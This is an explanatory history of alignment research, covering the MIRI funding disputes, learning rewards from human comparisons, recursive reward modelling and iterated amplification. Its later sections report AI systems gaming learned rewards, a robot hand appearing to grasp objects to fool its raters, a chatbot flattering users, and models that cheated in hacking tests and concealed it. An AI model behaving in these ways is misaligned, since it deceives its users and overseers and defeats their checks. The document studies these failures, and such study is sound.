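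The five results were not a fair sample of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, so it asked for work by newer staff. It also avoided older papers that Christiano might have helped write.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, despite "strong reservations". It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own verdict. MIRI had studied the problem for years while almost nobody else did, and Christiano, who had thought about it longest of the four advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had also been early to describe the alignment problem and had inspired other researchers. Part of the money was a reward for the time MIRI's senior staff had put into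 the review. However, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject, and worried that its staff had little experience of machine learning. It thought any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible.

### What a bad review proves

MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable, but was more confident than the reviewers that the two papers they had dismissed were steps in the right direction, because the papers had led directly to logical induction. It allowed that its explanations might be weak, or that the papers alone might not be enough to judge their importance. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) answered individual reviewers and included his earlier predictions that external reviewers had an 8% chance of thinking *Asymptotic Convergence* good on its own and a 20% chance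 of thinking the same of *Inductive Coherence*. MIRI's staff also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper they had submitted that was written for academic readers.

If MIRI was right about this, the bad reviews were weak evidence. Suppose an important paper has a 20% chance of pleasing reviewers and an unimportant one has a 5% chance. A funder who initially gives a paper a 50% chance of being important should lower that only to about 46% after a bad review, but raise it to 80% after a good one. But if bad reviews are weak evidence, a funder has few ways to find out that a programme is failing, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

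*MIRI update and fundraising case*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing as much good as possible with money and careers, argued that alignment might turn out to be many times harder than building AI, in which case the world was badly misallocating its research effort. One new donor found the comparison with a graduate student unfair, and said they would be "ecstatic" if someone told a bright student to work on AI safety and found work like MIRI's up to three years later. A reviewer denied that the comparison rested on a count of papers. The donor thought MIRI might be building useful theory and explaining it badly, and gave it the benefit of the doubt, whereas Open Philanthropy suspected that research whose value was so hard to explain might not have much value.

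### Dewey's 10%

The detailed reasoning behind the 2016 review was not published. Dewey (2017) gave a personal account in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. The best case Dewey could find for the work was that designers who do not understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, that even small mistakes in a very powerful system could be catastrophic, and that people may be unable to intervene afterwards.

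Dewey put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no complete set of axioms that had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, and AIXI, the closest example, had not. The theory also had few strong advocates among AI researchers, which lowered his estimate of the chance that a mature version would significantly help people build safe AI to about 20%, assuming little other safety research. He reduced this to about 10% after accounting for other research.

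He instead favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, largely as Christiano had proposed. Such a system need not understand people perfectly. Christiano had argued that even a vague model of its users would be enough for it to infer that they did not want to die, and that many roughly correct models would lead it to ask them what to do.

Dewey also gave a reason to distrust his second step. He believed MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory that few professional philosophers had taken up. He blamed poor communication and social barriers, but doubted that these explained the response of AI researchers, because the technical advisers had studied the work closely and cared about the problem. He still wanted somebody to pursue MIRI's agenda, since few others would, and thought MIRI was about the right size.

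Soares replied that basic theory helps with many failures at once. He compared the mistakes he feared to the way the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, a choice made in the early 1970s that was still causing security flaws decades later. But he expected that a serious flaw in an AI design would usually produce a system that did not work. Sotala compared MIRI's theory to temporal logic, which programmers use to specify how processes that share data should take turns. Temporal logic covers only part of a program, but it helps prevent errors that are otherwise hard to avoid. Sotala's comparison was a useful answer to Dewey's demand for precedents, although it supports a more modest theory than the complete description Dewey was assessing.

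Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better partly because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that it was also easier to criticise, because he was already writing code for it. He thought many of its problems would eventually arise for MIRI too. For example, the ideal reasoners MIRI studied could fail in unfamiliar situations, much as trained networks could. He thought MIRI would also have to break thinking down into safe steps, as he was trying to do with a method called capability amplification. Dai was not convinced that this was the same problem, because MIRI's agent would have clearly defined values, while Christiano's method started from people who did not know theirs. If Christiano was right about the overlap, it made sense to work first on the problems the two programmes shared.

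In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the defences of this research into four kinds. The theory might be useful incidentally, clear up confused concepts, provide an exact specification for a safe AI, or help people predict what AI systems will do. Dewey doubted the specification argument most, while Soares mostly defended the research as a way to clear up concepts, which is one reason they found it hard to settle their disagreement.

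### Who was qualified to judge

Dai also pointed out, in the comments on Dewey's post, that all four advisers on the MIRI grant had a background in machine learning or favoured machine-learning approaches. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017, it did not seem to have consulted anyone comparably inclined to be critical, and two of its advisers, Christiano and Amodei, worked there. Steinhardt replied that he was critical of deep learning and still thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea. He added that he couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach and moved away from it. Dai answered with a list of contributors to MIRI's research forum. They would have understood the papers, but several soon joined MIRI, so they would not have been much more independent.

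Sociologists have since studied this overlap more widely. In a 2024 First Monday article, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community" whose members build a movement and produce knowledge at the same time. They argued that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. That fits the MIRI case, in which a funder chose reviewers partly for their concern about the problem. But the study describes how the community works, and cannot show whether Open Philanthropy's verdict on a particular theorem was wrong.

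A reader could also support MIRI without settling the dispute. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s highly reliable agent design work* quotes Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, who argued for a portfolio of research based on different assumptions. She thought MIRI's work belonged in it because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

### The second grant

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. The grant was an eighth of what Open Philanthropy had committed to OpenAI. The main reason for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and considered outstanding by others in the field.

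Logical induction treats the probabilities of mathematical claims as prices in a market. A claim pays $1 if it is true, and simple programs buy and sell. The method requires that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market priced every claim in an endless series of true ones at 50 cents, a program that spotted the pattern could gain 50 cents on each, without limit. The prices must therefore approach $1, and they can do so before anyone has proved the individual claims. MIRI's algorithm satisfies this requirement but is far too slow for practical use.

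Open Philanthropy stressed that most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now thought the case for a "nontrivial chance" that MIRI's research would prove extremely valuable was much stronger. It had also made more grants in the area, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. One expert's enthusiasm can justify a large change of mind if bad work rarely attracts such enthusiasm, but it is weaker evidence if a funder consults many experts and gives most weight to the one who disagrees with the rest.

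### After deep learning succeeded

In the 2013 conversation Yudkowsky had said that neural networks "lost". Steinhardt corrected him at once, calling them "the hottest thing around". Deep learning went on to produce the most capable AI systems of the following decade, and the advisers had expected MIRI's agenda to help least in that case. Steinhardt and Amodei were also wrong to think that it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI. Researchers still cannot do this reliably for large language models.

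MIRI changed course several times. Taylor left in 2017, and little further work on the machine learning agenda followed. In 2018 MIRI announced new lines of research whose results it would keep private by default, and in 2020 it said that this research had largely failed. It then turned to policy and public outreach. A reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change because they thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time.

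These events support the funder's doubts about whether the theory would be useful, but they don't settle whether the funder chose the right alternatives. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, reopened that question on LessWrong in *What just happened?* (2026), where he criticised Karnofsky's judgment. In a second post, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he argued that alignment researchers had helped the leading companies advance AI in the name of safety. A commenter on the first post wrote that Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI had made the world much more dangerous, while MIRI's failed attempt had not.

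Dai objected that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team, and that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for the attempt. He cited a plan from about 2013, which he could not remember MIRI retracting until much later, and what Taylor had told him. The reply was that MIRI's plan at least failed safely, because its first step was to understand agents before building one. An early contributor to agent foundations defended the field less strongly, and saw little connection between it and the AI systems that companies were now developing. The contributor called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left it to others to decide whether it deserved money.

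## Learning a reward from human comparisons

In June 2016 the four machine learning researchers who advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's work, along with two co-authors, published their own agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They looked for ways to prevent accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend, in the kinds of system companies were already building. Olah complained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". One of the agenda's five problems was the cost of human judgment. A year later Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a network to predict human judgments and used its predictions as the reward. OpenAI later used the same method to train ChatGPT.

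### When checking takes too long

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase to save time, disable its vision so that it sees no mess, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. Habits it learned in the office might also be dangerous in a factory. The remaining problem, which Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight, arises when designers can recognise good work but it is impractical to check it often.

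The owner might want the robot to do whatever would please them most after a few hours inspecting the result. They can't spend that long on every training attempt, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals are incomplete. For example, the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and an owner who sees a clean floor may not notice that the phone is gone.

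Amodei and colleagues suggested studying this as "semi-supervised" reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. It would have to learn which easily observed signals predict the real reward. A cleaning robot, for instance, might find that the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt usually predicts the owner's answer. Such an agent has little reason to hide a mess, because doing so would make visible dirt a less informative signal without improving the result of the inspection.

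In this example, the owner could judge the work correctly given enough time. Researchers now also use "scalable oversight" for the harder problem of supervising a system whose work people could not judge even with unlimited time.

The agenda also warned that a learned reward function with a great many inputs may give absurdly high values to some unusual combination of them, and that an agent may find it. It noted that designers could train the reward function in advance and freeze it so that the agent cannot influence it, but they would then be unable to correct it. Both problems appeared in later experiments.

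In a 2016 submission to the White House, MIRI recommended the agenda alongside its own two. MIRI also called it "very promising" in a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute reposted.

### Two clips and a choice

A person can easily recognise a backflip but cannot demonstrate one to a simulated one-legged robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's current behaviour. For each pair, the person chose the better clip, declared a tie, or said they could not tell.

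A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices. It predicts a reward for each moment of a clip, and the total for the clip is R. The probability that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the model gives the first clip a total reward of 3 and the second a total of 1, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability 0.88. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. It is 0.13 if the person chooses the first clip and 2.13 if they choose the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these penalties, so a surprising choice changes the network much more than an expected one.

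The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model published in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The formula also has the same form as the "noisy rationality" model from inverse reinforcement learning, with clips in place of actions.

Under this formula, mistakes become extremely rare as the gap between two clips grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. This lowers the prediction in the example from 0.88 to 0.84 and caps all predictions at 0.95. It does not correct mistakes that people make consistently, which the reward model learns as preferences.

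Meanwhile, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize predicted reward. As its behaviour changes, people compare new clips and the reward model keeps learning. The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people mainly about pairs for which the models' predictions differed. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The paper credits earlier work for most of these ideas. Riad Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic approach in 2012, on much simpler tasks and with features chosen by hand. Aaron Wilson and colleagues had asked for comparisons of short segments that same year, but they simulated the human answers. Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks. Because their clips were short, they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human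 time. They described their method as the special case of Hadfield-Menell's assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

### How well it worked

To measure how well the agent did, the researchers chose tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. People made 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The researchers also ran versions in which a program made the comparisons using the true reward.

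| Task | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | Nearly as good |
| BeamRider, Pong | As good or close, with a program's comparisons |
| Seaquest | Close in the end but slower, with a program's comparisons |
| Qbert | The same with a program's comparisons; with people's, the agent never passed the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never as good, but the agent improved a lot |
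| Enduro | Better, with people's comparisons |

In most of the games, people's comparisons worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward. People preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to overtaking, which gave it something to learn from. People also did better than the program at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because they were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

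"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the abstract of the conference version gives the figure as about 0.1%. Contractors usually answered in three to five seconds. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36, roughly as much as the computing.

These results are good evidence that comparisons can replace a reward function on such tasks. However, each robotics result with human feedback came from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks. The results are weaker evidence that the method discovers what people value. The contractors received written descriptions of good and bad behaviour in each task, for example that the robot "should move to the right as fast as possible", so the comparisons gave the agent a goal that someone had already put into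 words.

The researchers then taught behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers had spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and the result was less elegant. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* emphasised that as little as half an hour of feedback from someone with no technical training was sometimes enough.

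The method often failed when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same movements. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from early clips, and it received no later comparisons from which to learn the rest.

A second failure was harder to correct with more feedback. A simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Without those lines, even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would have rewarded the trick. Christiano's secret-message example has the same problem.

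The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) reported Amodei's warning that the results so far applied only to very simple environments.

### Agents that help to judge other agents

In November 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers made this method the centre of a long-term plan. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed dividing the learning between a reward model, which learns what to achieve, and an agent, which learns how to achieve it. Developers could then check the goal separately from the behaviour, and use a better learning algorithm without teaching the goal again.

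The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and neural networks had already learned concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what a cat looks like. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues noted that this second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether "yes" is right. It may still hold if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one.

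They argued that a good enough reward model would solve a class of safety problems at once, including harmful side effects and resistance to being switched off. If any acceptable behaviour exists, they reasoned, some reward function leads to it, such as one that rewards the agent only when everything it has done so far is acceptable. This is true, but it doesn't show that a network could learn that function from a practical amount of feedback, as they acknowledged. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser had left the same question open.

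"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling for work that people cannot evaluate on their own. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task they can judge. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which in turn helps with A₃. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would take far too long to read a whole novel for each piece of feedback, but assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants with reward modelling too.

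The user has to break the evaluation down completely, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. If no assistant looks for plagiarism, for example, the agent could score well by copying a good novel. Leike and colleagues suggested training another agent to point out missing checks. They did not know whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next. If each step preserved 99% of what the user intended and errors never cancelled out, ten steps would preserve about 90%.

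Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into two kinds. An agent "games" the reward when it finds behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and it "tampers" with the reward when it interferes with the process that computes it. Researchers had seen gaming in an earlier experiment, in which they trained a new agent on a frozen, fully trained reward model for an Atari game. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. A better reward model could in principle prevent gaming, but Leike and colleagues called the question of whether this works in practice "possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach. They stressed that they were proposing a research direction that might fail, and they did not address whose preferences an agent should serve.

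### The reception on LessWrong

When Vika (2018) announced the plan on LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, Wei Dai asked whether it contained anything new, since Christiano had already suggested applying reward modelling recursively. Dai was pleased that Christiano's approach would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind apparently had no independent approach. Leike wasn't entirely sure how the two proposals were related. Christiano replied that the plan fitted his broader framework, iterated amplification, although he understood that DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently.

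Dai's main objection was that human users are not themselves safe. People judge well only in a narrow range of familiar situations, and a powerful AI might quickly change their surroundings drastically. Leike agreed that this was important and said DeepMind was thinking about it, but considered it outside the scope of the plan. He thought aligning one agent with one user was the hardest technical part of the problem.

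Dai answered that a proper definition of this part has to account for the user's own flaws. Suppose the user were an AI whose utility function gave sensible answers for familiar cases and random ones elsewhere. An agent that maximised this function would be aligned with the user on a simple definition, but it might act on the random answers. Dai thought researchers could reasonably practise on an imaginary user with no such flaws, provided they made clear how much would remain unsolved. The objection challenges the plan's first assumption, because a system cannot learn a user's intentions about situations in which the user has none.

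Others doubted that the method was safety research. One critic later complained that people working on human feedback were not trying to make progress on "alignment's core problems". Even if the reward model is correct, the agent trained on it can still be inner misaligned. Leike and colleagues discussed a milder form of this problem, in which an agent behaves as if it had a different reward, for instance because it has explored too little.

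Christiano answered that somebody had to try the simple method first. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in its deeper faults. The experiments largely removed that objection.

### Into language models

Christiano had hoped from the beginning to use the method on language models, and built a prototype in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI. It did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about that time, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language model project in 2019. By September 2020, when *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020) brought the work to the attention of LessWrong readers, OpenAI was using it to train models that summarise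 text. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and Leike took over the team. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike later co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research.

With language models, people compare two pieces of text instead of two clips. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* illustrates why this is difficult with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. There is no correct answer to which is better. People's preferences also change over time, and may shift as they label more examples, but the reward model treats each answer as independent and reduces preferences to a single number.

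Suppose 60% of people prefer rhyming poems and 40% prefer free verse. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this split by giving rhyming poems a reward 0.41 higher than free verse. The reward model then predicts the votes accurately, but a language model that maximises the reward will write rhyming poems for everyone. The formula treats a lasting disagreement between people as noise in one person's judgment.

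ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) famous and started an argument about whether safety researchers should have developed the method. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers can learn more about how the simple method fails by building it than by speculating, and that it supplies parts needed for more ambitious proposals such as recursive reward modelling. He did not think all RLHF research was good for safety, and wanted each project to address a failure that mattered.

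Critics thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so would bring dangerous systems sooner. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI research as much as $10 billion of investment would have, and thought most of this was due to RLHF, because RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, and that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it much easier for people to try. He thought ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also argued that people had underestimated language models and would soon have realized this anyway.

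Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

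The critic later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a test. It had reportedly been trained on example conversations without RLHF, and it behaved so badly in public that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Other commenters pointed out that Microsoft might have trained it poorly, and that it could search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it. These differences make the comparison weak evidence about RLHF.

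Another commenter argued that the safety researchers had achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and had otherwise done harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something earlier or differently can matter a great deal even if others would eventually have done it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it does not show how large the benefits were. The estimates in weeks cover only the harm from speeding up AI, and nobody offered a comparable figure for the safety research that RLHF made possible.

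Researchers also disagreed about whether RLHF hides problems. A model trained to please its evaluators may learn to avoid only the bad behavior they notice. Christiano agreed that this could happen but thought RLHF made such failures easier to produce and study in the laboratory. For example, researchers could deliberately train a model with a weak evaluator, then use a stronger one to find what the weak one had missed.

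### Flattery and cheating

By 2025 developers were combining human comparisons with other signals. AI systems made many of the comparisons, and in mathematics and programming developers increasingly rewarded models for answers that a program verified as correct.

Training a model on human approval can reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it, because it praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said that one likely cause was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had made several changes at once, so the effect of the ratings can't be separated from the rest, but the flattery is what one would expect if people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object because it was in front of the camera, a flattering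 answer can win approval by looking better than it is, but visual cues like the white lines added for the robot won't help people detect it.

Flattery does not affect automatic checks, but using them brings back the problem of writing goals by hand. A program that tests code will also accept code that passes the tests by a trick, as the experiments with MONA showed.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat without being prompted to. The tests were hacking exercises in simulated computer systems, with clear rules and an intended route to a hidden string of text. The models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning, and did not reliably admit to it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates for five models, which ranged from 7.8%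 of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. If every model had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the differences between models from the same company could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates probably isn't. We can't tell from the rates alone which part of training made the difference, or whether the models that cheat least have learned to be honest or only to avoid the kinds of cheating their developers test for.

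Similar behaviour occurs outside such exercises. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that the evaluation group METR began in 2026, lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide something. The catalogue includes only known cases, so it cannot show how common this behaviour is.

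## Iterated amplification

Training on human comparisons works only for tasks that people can judge. In blog posts from 2015 and 2016, Christiano looked for a way past this limit. A person who cannot answer a hard question alone may be able to answer it with help from many copies of the current AI assistant. Christiano called this amplification. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers as the group, a step called distillation. The person repeats the process on harder questions with copies of the new model. Recursive reward modelling is similar, but the helpers judge work instead of answering questions.

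In 2018 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, summarised the scheme in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. OpenAI published its first experiments that October, and the AI Alignment Forum republished Christiano's posts as a sequence in the autumn. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as being in "its very early stages".

### The algorithm

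Call the person H, and the assistant after n rounds Aₙ. The next assistant is

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

In Amplify(H, Aₙ), H receives a question, sends smaller questions to copies of Aₙ, and combines their replies into an answer. Distil trains a single model to predict that answer without the smaller questions.

Cotra compared this to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network picks moves quickly, a search using the network finds better ones, and DeepMind trained the network to pick those without searching. The rules of Go determine who wins, but amplification has no outside score, so the goal is defined only by how H splits up questions and combines the answers.

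*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. Nobody can train an AI on the long-term results, because each result takes about ten years to arrive. Instead, a human expert could ask copies of an AI assistant which design is more useful, which costs less, and what might go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into which passengers each design serves badly, how many people it can carry and how often it will break down, while the question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The expert then has to decide how much extra money a more reliable service is worth. This is a value judgment, and the hope is that a model trained on the resulting answers learns such judgments from the expert along with the facts.

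At first the assistant's replies are useless, so H can answer only easy questions, and the assistant learns to copy those answers. With an assistant that can handle easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones. The group does not have to be efficient, because the next model still has something to learn even if ten agents working together do only 10% better than one.

The scheme fails if H and the helpers do no better than one helper, if the group stops trying to do what H wants, or if training fails to preserve either the ability or the intention. Wei Dai explained on LessWrong that Christiano meant each model to be corrigible, trying to help the user and keep the user in control, rather than to carry a utility function forward. Corrigibility might survive small copying errors better than a detailed set of values would. Dai warned that this advantage might not be real, because corrigibility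 might be just as hard to learn.

### Five toy problems

Christiano and colleagues tested the training procedure on five problems that a program can split up. In one, a rule reshuffles 64 items. To find where an item ends up after 13 reshuffles, H asks where it is after six and where an item starting from there would be after six more, then looks up the last step. An assistant that can handle up to k reshuffles therefore lets H handle up to 2k + 1. Starting from single reshuffles, five rounds of this cover any number up to 63.

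A short program stood in for H. A second network learned to imitate this program, so the researchers had to query the program only thousands of times.

| Problem | How H splits a question | Times the researchers consulted H |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reshuffling | Halve the number of reshuffles | 7,000 |
| Value of a variable defined by two others | Find the value of each | 6,000 |
| Sum over all strings that fit a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the sums | 10,000 |
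| Label of the tree containing a given point | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path through a network | Find the first point on the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The assistants learned almost as quickly as networks trained on tens of millions of correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computing. This result shows that the loop can be stable even though the assistant learns from a group that contains copies of itself. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it does not show that people can split up interesting questions, because H was a program and the researchers had chosen problems with known solutions.

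### People consulting people

Christiano's ideal version of the group involves no training. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, he imagined that Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH" and follows a suggestion by Yudkowsky. Christiano thought HCH was the best available precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment". His 2012 definition had relied on one simulated person thinking for as long as necessary. HCH replaces that person with a tree of people who each think briefly.

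If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree never produces an answer. One commenter suggested that Hugh answer whatever he can and split the rest into simpler questions. Another, cousin_it, pointed out that the definition may also allow several solutions, including one in which the machine always gives an answer that brainwashes Hugh into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that designers would have to rule out such cases.

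cousin_it also asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but noted that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

A real system would use a prediction algorithm in place of the perfect machine. The system could not be more capable than the algorithm, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a more guarded Hugh would limit what the system could do but make it more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

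### Can small steps add up to an insight?

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote his objections, which he later published with Christiano's replies as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real but disagreed about how hard they would be to overcome.

Yudkowsky first objected that a system made of well-meaning parts is not necessarily well-meaning itself. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules to exchange messages in Chinese. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person does not, and so could not use it to order the food they like. Similarly, thousands of kind people who each carry out one step of a computation cannot make the result kind if none of them understands the computation.

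Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that is hard to explain to anyone who does not know calculus. He imagined agents that start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stop running. He did not see how any number of them could invent the method unless they were unwittingly operating a larger intelligence, whose aims might differ from their own.

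Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular processes that search for bad results. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process and combine them without introducing one, rather than rely on good parts to make a good whole. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out an unaligned search together. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can break down thinking, and wanted to settle it by experiment.

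Readers tried to find how finely work could be split before the method stopped working. One reader thought that scientists working for a week each could probably reproduce any human intellectual progress, since they could absorb the others' findings in a day or two. But the reader doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week, unless they acted as "human transistors". A 40-hour week contains only 240 ten-minute sessions, far fewer than ten million, so the doubt was about context rather than the amount of labour.

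Dai had raised the related problem that some skills exist only as habits in a trained brain, and the person can use them only on the kind of material they trained on. For example, if a translator has a feel for whole sentences but each copy of the translator sees only a single word, no arrangement of the copies can recover that skill. Christiano accepted this, but argued that the group could relearn the skill from data, as long as people who had never had it could still work out a good way to learn it. This is a reasonable answer if the group can put what it learns into words, but it gives up most of the expertise that made the person worth copying.

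Christiano expected good demonstrations, at least for parts of hard tasks, within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, he said progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

### Ought's experiments

Some of the experiments came from Ought, a research non-profit that studied "factored cognition", the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces that make sense on their own. Ought (2018) built a web application, Mosaic, in which people answered questions by asking further questions, and a simpler one called Relay.

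*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 programmers used Relay in late 2018. Each worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. The time spent varied widely between problems, as only 25 had more than five players.

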